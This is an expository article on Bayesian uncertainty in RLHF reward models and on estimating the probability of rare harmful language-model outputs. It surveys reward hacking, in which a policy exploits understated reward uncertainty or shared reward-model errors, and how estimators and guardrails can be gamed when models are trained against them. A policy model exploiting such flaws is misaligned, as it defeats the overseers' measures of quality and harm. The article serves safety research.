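In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

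A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The developer then trains the language model, now called the policy, to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from its starting point. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales. A simpler method, best-of-$N$, leaves the policy unchanged, draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

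Both methods can optimise the reward too far, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. In *overoptimisation*, or reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applied best-of-$N$ to school mathematics problems, where accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at $N=512$. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against a reward model and treated a larger model's judgements as correct. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the level of guessing.

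### What each method represents

A reward model usually consists of a pretrained *backbone*, which turns the prompt and answer into a list of features $z$, and a small *head*, which turns the features into a reward. The full posterior would cover every weight in both, but the usual methods represent only part of it.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | The heads | The backbone |
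| Ensemble of adapters | Small low-rank changes to the backbone's layers, and the heads | The pretrained weights underneath |
| Ensemble of whole models | All weights, as far as random seeds lead to different results | Often the pretrained starting point |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | A linear head | The backbone |
| Laplace approximation, adapter | The adapter's weights | The pretrained weights underneath |
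| Dropout | Which features the network randomly switches off | All trained weights |
| Variational head | The head or its output, and sometimes each answer's features | The backbone |

An ensemble gives the mean and standard deviation of its members' rewards. Each member is produced by a training run, not drawn from the posterior, so the ensemble's standard deviation has no guaranteed relation to the posterior's. The spread from dropout depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses, and does not necessarily shrink with more data.

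The *Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve at the peak of the posterior. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix $H$, which measures how sharply the log posterior curves there. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply it only to the head, which has about 512 weights, because $H$ would be too large to store for the whole model. For a linear head,

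$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top, \qquad \text{deviation of the reward} = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, and $\lambda$ comes from the prior. Suppose the head has a single weight with a fitted value of 1, and there are 400 comparisons in which the feature differs by 1. Ignoring the prior, $H$ is 79 and the weight's standard deviation is 0.11.

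The reported standard deviation is large for an answer whose features are unlike those in the comparisons. But if the backbone gives a manipulative answer the same features as a good one, both get the same reward and the same standard deviation. Fixing the backbone also shrinks the head's uncertainty, as a mean-field fit would. If a head weight has a correlation of 0.95 with a backbone weight, fixing the backbone weight reduces the head weight's standard deviation from 1 to 0.31.

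Variational heads learn their uncertainty during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the backbone deterministic and uses distributions over the head's weights and over a set of hidden factors for each answer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a model to read example comparisons in its prompt and output a distribution over the probability that one answer is better. Its training objective is an ELBO with an adjustable weight on the KL term.

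The paper proves that the best output for a single training comparison depends only on the prior and this weight. With a uniform prior and a weight of 1, the optimum is the exact posterior after one vote for the preferred answer, with a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. But the paper's selected model uses a weight of 0.1 divided by the number of examples. With eight examples, the optimum is the posterior after 80 unanimous votes, with a mean of 98.8% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A trained network can't adjust its output separately for each comparison, so its outputs will differ from these optima. Still, the chosen prior and weight determine the target confidence, which is the same for easy and hard comparisons.

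### Converged losses and agreeing members

When the training loss levels off, the optimiser has probably found weights that fit the comparisons about as well as it can. This does not show how many other weights would fit equally well, which the uncertainty estimate should measure.

With some ensembles, better convergence removes the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the members are linear heads on the same frozen backbone, trained on the same data with the same quadratic penalty on their weights. The loss has only one minimum, and every member converges to it. The reported uncertainty falls to zero whether there are 100 comparisons or 100,000, and any disagreement before they converge is numerical error. With more complex heads, the loss can have several minima, but developers may still have to keep the heads apart, for example by penalising each one for moving away from its own random starting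 point. The reported uncertainty then depends partly on the strength of that penalty.

The loss can also leave the spread too large. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, so ensemble members can give different rewards even when they predict the same preferences. Adding a term to the loss that keeps the rewards close to zero can prevent this.

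Whole reward models trained with different seeds disagree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with identical settings, and their scores for one answer about the creators of Superman varied widely. But disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between members of an ensemble. Suppose each member's error is the sum of two independent parts, a shared one with a standard deviation of 0.95 and an individual one with a standard deviation of 0.31. The total error has a standard deviation of about 1.0, but the standard deviation between members is only about 0.31, however many members there are. Members that share a pretrained base and training data can easily share a bias toward long or confident answers, much as MCMC chains can share an error that R-hat misses.

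### Selection by a lower bound

A cautious developer might score each answer by its mean reward minus two standard deviations. Suppose answer A has a mean of 2.0 and a true standard deviation of 1.0, so its score should be 0.0. Answer B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so it scores 1.1 and should win. If the reward model's estimate of A's standard deviation is 0.31, A scores 1.38 and wins instead. The real chance that A's reward is below 1.1 is 18%, but the estimated standard deviation gives 0.2%.

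Best-of-n selection can make such mistakes common among the selected answers even if they are rare among the policy's answers. Suppose only one answer in 100 is like A, with an understated deviation, and the rest are like B. Best-of-512 then selects an answer like A 99.4% of the time, because it does so whenever at least one of the 512 candidates is like A. The reported deviations are therefore wrong for nearly all the answers the developer uses, even though they are correct for 99% of the answers the policy gives.

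Training the policy has a similar effect. With $\beta=0.1$, understating A's deviation multiplies A's weight relative to B by $e^{13.8}$, or about a million. The optimiser needs no information about which deviations are wrong, because an understated deviation raises the score and the optimiser moves towards high scores.

### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, February 2026) is the most systematic comparison of these methods. It tests an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Laplace approximation on a linear head. The models learned from three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparison pairs, and the final tests used a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The backbones were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and versions with up to 8 billion weights that their developers had already trained as reward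 models on about 26 million pairs. The adapters and dropout ran only on models with up to 4 billion weights because they require more computation.

Model size and initialisation had the largest effect on performance. The Laplace head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads after training on the smallest data set. Both methods keep the backbone fixed, and both did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the authors attribute to greater overconfidence.

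The paper measures calibration in two ways. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, with predictions grouped by stated probability. The *expected bound calibration error* counts only the amount by which the observed frequency falls outside the reported upper or lower bounds. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the expected bound calibration error below 0.04, though the latter rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

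These numbers are weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are right. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison would give a bound error of zero. Bounds with no width would give half the ordinary calibration error, since each comparison counts once in each direction and the errors are symmetric. A model with a calibration error below 0.10 would therefore have a bound error below 0.05 even if it reported no uncertainty.

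The paper's ranking score is more informative because it rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' reward intervals do not overlap. Under the paper's formula, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.40 if it is confident about everything and 0.95 if it is confident only when it is right.

The Laplace version in the tests also gives narrower intervals than the formula above. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$, which reduces the computation needed for updates. These factors are never above 1/4, so where the data outweigh the prior, leaving them out at least halves the reported deviation. In the one-weight example, it falls from 0.11 to 0.05. The bounds then extend only half a deviation either side of the mean, compared with two for the ensemble of heads. A tuned multiplier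 like this may suit the benchmark, but the result is not a posterior interval in the ordinary sense.

*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. Its results therefore concern answers from existing data sets, not answers an optimiser has selected for their scores.

### When uncertainty raises the reward

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that a Bayesian should penalise uncertain rewards only under an extra assumption. They ask what single number should replace the reward in the training objective when the reward has a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

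One derivation treats each answer as "optimal" with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ and averages over the uncertain reward. Because the exponential curves upwards, the chance of a higher reward adds more than the chance of a lower one takes away, so uncertainty *raises* the effective reward. The other derivation lets an adversary choose a worse reward distribution, at a cost of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the believed one. Uncertainty then *lowers* the effective reward. For a bell curve, the two results are

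$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

A penalty is therefore a choice to guard against errors in the posterior, and does not follow from having a posterior alone. The second formula also connects three common ways to combine an ensemble. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the mean. For a general distribution, the adversarial result approaches the lowest member's reward as $\beta$ goes to zero. For a normal distribution, it is the mean minus a multiple of the variance at intermediate values of $\beta$.

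The table applies these rules to answers A and B, with $\beta=0.5$.

| Rule | A, true deviation | A, understated deviation | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Mean minus two deviations | 0.00 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Adversarial | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.46 |
| Averaged over the posterior | 3.00 | 2.10 | 1.54 |

Both cautious rules choose B when the deviation is correct and A when it is understated. The adversarial rule is especially sensitive because it squares the deviation, which makes A's penalty about ten times too small. Developers often tune the penalty's size, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that this tuning may be compensating for poor calibration. But a larger multiplier fully corrects the problem only if every answer's deviation is understated by the same factor.

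Small ensembles add random error to uncertainty estimates. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, even if the members are independent draws from a bell curve. Answer A beats answer B if A's reported deviation falls below 0.45. If A's mean stays at 2.0, five such draws would give a deviation that low about 6% of the time. If the optimiser can choose among 50 independent answers like A, the probability that at least one beats B is about 96%. With 20 members, the chance that a single answer like A beats B is below one in 1,000. Adding members therefore works well against this error, but it doesn't reduce errors that the members share.

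### Evidence on penalties and reward hacking

Penalising disagreement between reward models became popular in 2023, when Thomas Coste and colleagues found that combining an ensemble's scores cautiously reduced overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same year that ensembles reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, because the policy could still exploit features that all the members wrongly rewarded.

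Banerjee and colleagues provide some of the clearest later evidence in favour. Their method keeps the policy closer to its starting point on answers whose rewards have high variance. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with it and 80 without, using their ten reward models, and judged the results with a larger reward model. With the method, 5% of policies ended up worse than the starting point, compared with 29% without it. The average reward did not differ significantly between the two groups.

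Their theory assumes that reward errors average zero and are independent between answers, which rules out a reward model that consistently overrates answers with some bad feature. In their other six experiments, a language model gave each answer a range of scores. Training used random values from that range and the midpoint counted as the true score, so the errors averaged zero by construction. The risk fell in all six, with the smallest drop from 48% to 41% and the largest from 36% to 7%.

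Ono and colleagues found much more mixed results for ensembles. The table gives the percentage of answers that a stronger model preferred to a reference answer. The ensemble method subtracts a multiple of the variance between three reward models. The last-layer method, called AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from a single model's features and training data. Their own sign method calculates the smallest change to the head that would move an answer from one side of its group's average reward to the other. If a small change is enough, the method shrinks or reverses the answer's effect on training.

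| Task and policy | Before training | No penalty | Ensemble | Last layer | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
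| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble penalty was worse than no penalty on all four summary tasks. It did better on the instruction tasks, but only because ordinary training made the policies worse and the penalty kept them close to where they started. The comparison is somewhat biased against ensembles, because the three members were smaller models, chosen to keep the total size equal. However, larger members did not help the smallest policy, and several of the figures for the larger policies come from a single run.

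The last-layer and sign methods did better, even though both ignore uncertainty in the backbone. The sign method's measure agreed fairly well with the effect of disturbing the whole reward model (a rank correlation of 0.72), so the head was a reasonable guide to the rest in this case. But the sign method did not replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced $\beta$ to 0.001, the true reward collapsed with or without their method.

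*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed data set can increase reward hacking when the policy later learns from new answers. In its account, the later stage maximises the ensemble's mean reward even where the members disagree strongly, and the policy quickly finds answers that some members score too highly. This is an argument for keeping the penalty for disagreement in the later stage, but it also means that conservative training in the first stage does not guarantee a safe policy after the second.

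### The case for imperfect uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can be useful for choosing answers without being a correct posterior, as long as it tends to be larger for answers whose rewards are too high. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and use its prediction error as a penalty. This method is not designed to calculate a posterior, but at $N=512$ the penalty raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%.

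Choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward gave 80.3%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks of a different kind, this method gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the reward and penalty together and 1.7% for the reward alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding unusual answers. This is sensible when typical answers are good, but it offers little protection against errors common among typical answers.

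A Bayesian design can also improve the reward itself. Duan and colleagues use a prior that drives most of the reward's factors towards zero. On test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. This is direct evidence of less bias towards long answers, one of the shared errors that an ensemble might miss, but it doesn't establish that the posterior has the right width.

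Uncertainty estimates can also be useful where mistakes do little harm. Cercola and colleagues use theirs to choose which comparisons to show to people. If the deviation is wrong, they waste a question or overlook a better one, but the new label is still a human judgement that can correct the reward model. A wrong penalty in policy training goes uncorrected unless someone collects new labels on the policy's answers.

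A developer who wants to rely on the deviations as probabilities should therefore test them on answers the optimiser has selected, using careful human judgements or a much stronger reward model as the reference. In the best-of-512 example, almost all the selected answers are of type A. On average, about 54% of their true rewards would lie more than two reported deviations from the mean, instead of the expected 5%. A test on random answers from the same policy would find about 5%, because only one in 100 of them has the wrong deviation.

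## Estimating the probability of rare model outputs

If people send a language model a billion prompts a day, an output with a probability of one in a billion will appear about once a day. A test on 100,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it. The quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M$ is the model, and $C$ is a check that equals 1 when the output is harmful. Even rarer outputs can matter, because they may become common when real inputs differ from $D$, for example when users search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

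In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a version of this problem with known answers. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings, Python code and English words. Instead of a harmful output, they studied how often a model would rank an arbitrary token (a word or piece of a word) first as the next token. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked tokens with frequencies between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

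### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, which makes the target output more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $t$ is the target token. Suppose the triggering inputs have a total probability of $10^{-8}$ under $p$ and 1% under $q$. If $q$ makes them all more likely by the same factor, each hit has a weight of $10^{-6}$, and the average is 1% of that, or $10^{-8}$, which is correct.

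Now suppose there is a second group of triggering inputs, with a probability of $9\times10^{-8}$ under $p$ but only $10^{-12}$ under $q$, so the correct answer is $10^{-7}$. A run of 65,536 draws has less than a one in ten million chance of including an input from the second group, so practically every run settles near $10^{-8}$, ten times too low. The estimator is still unbiased, because a rare run that included such an input would give it a weight of 90,000 and produce an estimate above 1, which offsets the low estimates from the other runs. If $q$ misses both groups, every run returns exactly zero and the runs agree perfectly. This is a premature stop, since the estimator converges to the correct answer in the limit but no feasible run is long enough to get near it.

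Wu and Hilton tested two versions. The first chooses each token independently and favours tokens that raise the target's score on average. The second uses a Metropolis random walk over whole inputs, so it can also find tokens that have an effect only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

Neither can work when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the code as random gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$.

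Newer methods estimate the probability of a whole harmful answer rather than a single token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers one fixed prompt at a time, draws answers from a deliberately unsafe model, and reweights them. For some prompts, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more ordinary samples. The unsafe model has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original, or the estimate will leave some out. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in harm. In their tests, which included modern large models, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. However, harmful answers with innocent-looking beginnings would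 presumably get little of the budget.

### Recombining activations

*Activation extrapolation* does not look for triggering inputs. It records a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), has four steps:

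1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the final activations, from which the model computes every token's score.
2. Find the smallest change from the average activation that would put the target token first, measured relative to how much the activations normally vary.
3. Split each recorded activation into a part along that direction and a remainder, in such a way that the two parts are uncorrelated.
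4. Combine every first part with every remainder, and report the fraction of the $n^2$ combinations that would produce the target.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$. But the last step treats the two parts as independent, just as a mean-field fit treats the unknowns in a posterior as independent.

Suppose an output occurs when two conditions both hold, each with a probability of $10^{-4}$. If they are independent, the output has a probability of $10^{-8}$. If the second condition holds in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the probability is $10^{-5}$, and the estimate that assumes independence is 1,000 times too low. If the conditions can never hold together, the probability is zero and the estimate is too high. More data on each condition separately would make the estimate more precise but would not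 correct this error. A user could look for cases where both conditions hold, but even at a probability of $10^{-5}$, 65,536 samples would contain none about half the time.

Making the parts uncorrelated does not solve this. Suppose two quantities share a random scale, so that both vary widely on some inputs and hardly at all on others. In one standard heavy-tailed model of this, a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the two are uncorrelated. But if each exceeds a high threshold with probability $10^{-4}$, both exceed it with probability about $5\times10^{-6}$, roughly 500 times the product of their individual probabilities.

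### Scoring the estimates

In Wu and Hilton's tests, both importance samplers beat QLD. QLD beat a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the target's margin over other tokens, and that method was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. The importance samplers often returned zero, and Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone estimating an unknown risk would not have.

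Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison in July without this adjustment. Their score is

$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^{\hat q}(t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where $q$ is now the true probability and $\hat q$ the estimate. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At $\alpha=1.5$ the two are about equally bad, and $\alpha=2$ is essentially Wu and Hilton's score. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the formula gives these penalties:

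| Estimate | $\alpha=1.5$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

On average, QLD now beat both importance samplers on all three models, under either penalty. Part of the change may come from Parulekar and Liu's fix for a bug in QLD's public code. The importance samplers' scores also depend heavily on $\varepsilon$, which determines the penalty for an estimate of zero.

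### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method based on *multilevel splitting*, which replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close the target token is to first place. It keeps the highest-scoring 40% and copies them until there are 2,000 again. MCMC then moves the copies, rejecting any move that would take one below the current cut-off. The method repeats this with increasing cut-offs until the target token comes first. If that takes 22 rounds, the estimate is about $0.4^{22}$, or $2\times10^{-9}$.

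This method beat QLD under the symmetric penalty, though only narrowly on the two-layer model, and lost to it when underestimates cost more.

| Model | QLD, $\alpha=1.5$ | Splitting, $\alpha=1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha=2$ | Splitting, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

The ranking changes because QLD's estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens, while splitting's estimates were centred closer to the true values but included some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that QLD might be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks, and that splitting suits uses in which false alarms are a serious problem. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token.

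Neither method did well in absolute terms. Guessing $10^{-7}$ for every token would give a symmetric penalty of at most 16.2 by the same formula, which is less than any average in the table. That guess relies on knowing that all the true values lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which a user would not know, but the comparison gives an idea of how much a few enormous errors contribute to the averages.

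QLD's tendency to overestimate is also too unreliable to serve as a safety margin. On hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, its average penalty at $\alpha=2$ was about 14,600. Even calling a one-in-a-billion event certain would give a penalty of less than 20, so QLD must have greatly underestimated some token probabilities. The independence assumption can cause errors in either direction, and QLD may not tend to overestimate on another model.

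The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so its estimated probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model under the symmetric penalty. But a 48% error is far too small to explain estimates that are wrong by factors of 1,000.

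### Agreement between runs that are wrong

Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times on each of 264 targets. Typically, repeated runs differed by at most about 25%, while the error varied between targets by factors from about 5 to more than 1,000. Chance differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in error. A user who judged the method's accuracy by how closely repeated runs agreed would therefore be far too confident.

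The MCMC diagnostics looked good too. The chains accepted about 57% of proposals, the theoretical ideal for this sampler, even in runs that ended in severe underestimates. In the runs where it was measured, the correlation between a chain's earlier and later scores faded within tens of steps, and the chains ran for 900 steps at each level.

The likely cause is that the chains converge to the wrong value. They sample from a distribution fitted to the activations, so even a perfect run would return the probability under that distribution. By default, the distribution treats the coordinates as independent and gives each a heavy tail. With this default, one of the estimates for 12 hexadecimal targets was at least 1,000 times too low. With a normal distribution instead, 11 of the 12 were that far off, and with even heavier tails than the default, none were. A version in which the coordinates shared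 a tail also had no such failures. Avoiding one failure in 12 is weak evidence that sharing a tail helps, but the difference between 11 failures with a normal distribution and none with the heavier tails is large. On two other kinds of input, the choice of tail made little difference, so a user who checked only those would not have learned how much it can matter.

All these results come from small models, single-token outputs, and inputs whose tokens are independent of each other. It is unknown whether the fitted distribution would be adequate for a large modern model.

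### The presumption of independence

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an example of one. ARC's approach starts from the presumption described in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). When researchers know nothing about how two events are related, they estimate the probability that both happen by multiplying the events' probabilities, and they revise the estimate if someone notices a connection.

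Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so presuming independence gives about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

The same reasoning fails for primes that differ by 1. It again gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities this reasoning produces do not account for the chance of overlooking such a connection. They also expect that some valid arguments will make an estimate worse. If an estimate stops changing as people add considerations, that is therefore only limited evidence that it is close to the truth.

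### Propagating means and covariances

To apply this idea to a neural network, one can start with a distribution over inputs and calculate an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Multiplying them by a weight matrix $W$ gives a Gaussian with mean exactly $W\mu$ and covariance exactly $W\Sigma W^\top$. The next operation is usually nonlinear, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is no longer Gaussian, but *covariance propagation* approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.

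For a single neuron, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the output can be a very poor approximation in the tail. If the neuron's input is a standard bell curve, its output after ReLU has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The output exceeds 4 with a probability of about $3\times10^{-5}$, but the bell curve approximation gives about $3\times10^{-10}$. In a wide random network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs that are nearly independent, so the sum is much closer to a bell curve.

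*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) improves on this by also tracking higher *cumulants*. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances. The higher ones are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, which are simple networks where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task is to estimate the average output of one given network over random inputs.

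The main theorem covers networks with polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and width $n$ (the number of neurons in each layer). It shows that, as $n$ grows and for sufficiently small error tolerances, the method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling to reach the same order of squared error. This error is averaged over random weights, so the theorem does not bound the error for any particular network.

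In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better when they had four. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

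The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's input in the last hidden layer exceeds 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,700 samples would take. The relative error was below 30% for probabilities around two in a million. At such probabilities, 5,700 samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero. The method beat the alternatives down to probabilities of around two in 100 million.

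### Matching sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a broader conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, that any kind of network has a "mechanistic" estimator at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, provided the estimator is given a short explanation of the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to detect the catastrophe. Estimating each condition separately takes about three million runs, but this is valid only if the explanation is right that the conditions are independent.

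So far, the successes have mostly been on random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for problems without learned parameters, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu opened a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, initially with eight hidden layers (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).

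ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that this holds for several kinds of problem but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which only requires the estimator to match sampling, remains a conjecture.

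### Trained networks

The May theorem does not cover trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make specific higher-order departures from a bell curve much more important, and the current method drops most of them. The problem is also unsolved for random networks that are narrow or very deep, and for inputs known only through examples, such as the prompts people send.

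ARC's own researchers point out that modelling activations one layer at a time discards too much information. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the answer and the input. The next layer computes the same function again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but a method that keeps only a simple summary of each layer loses the connection between the answer and the input, so it gives a match a probability of 50%. It treats one bit as two independent ones, much as loopy belief propagation counts the same evidence twice. If a harmful output required 20 such matches, the method would estimate its probability at about one in a million, even though the output always occurs. A single sample would reveal this error, unless the comparisons ran only after a rare trigger.

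The researchers conclude from this example that an estimator has to consider all the layers together. Critics object that tracking how every activation relates to every other could take at least as much computation as training the model. ARC answers that the estimator needs only the relationships that training selected, and can treat the rest as random. The estimator also has to produce only a best guess, so it doesn't need to allow for every possible combination of activations, unlike the ranges used to certify neural networks, which have to provide a guarantee. This is reasonable in principle, but it depends on identifying which relationships training selected, and missing one could make the estimate wrong by orders of magnitude.

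The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to monitor training and record structure in the model as it forms. It would then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. This creates the same danger as optimising against a reward model's uncertainty, because training could favour weights for which the estimate is too low. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained against it. ARC says in the same post that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

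## Harm bounds computed from a Bayesian posterior

Estimates of rare outputs describe a model's behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs, whereas a guardrail has to judge each action an AI system proposes before the system takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a guardrail with an exact posterior over theories of the world can, with high probability, never underestimate the chance of harm. Nobody can compute that posterior for realistic problems, so later work replaces it with a trained neural network.

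### The plausible set

A *theory* here is a complete account of how observations arise. It gives a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every proposed action. The guardrail starts with a prior over a possibly infinite list of theories and updates it after each observation.

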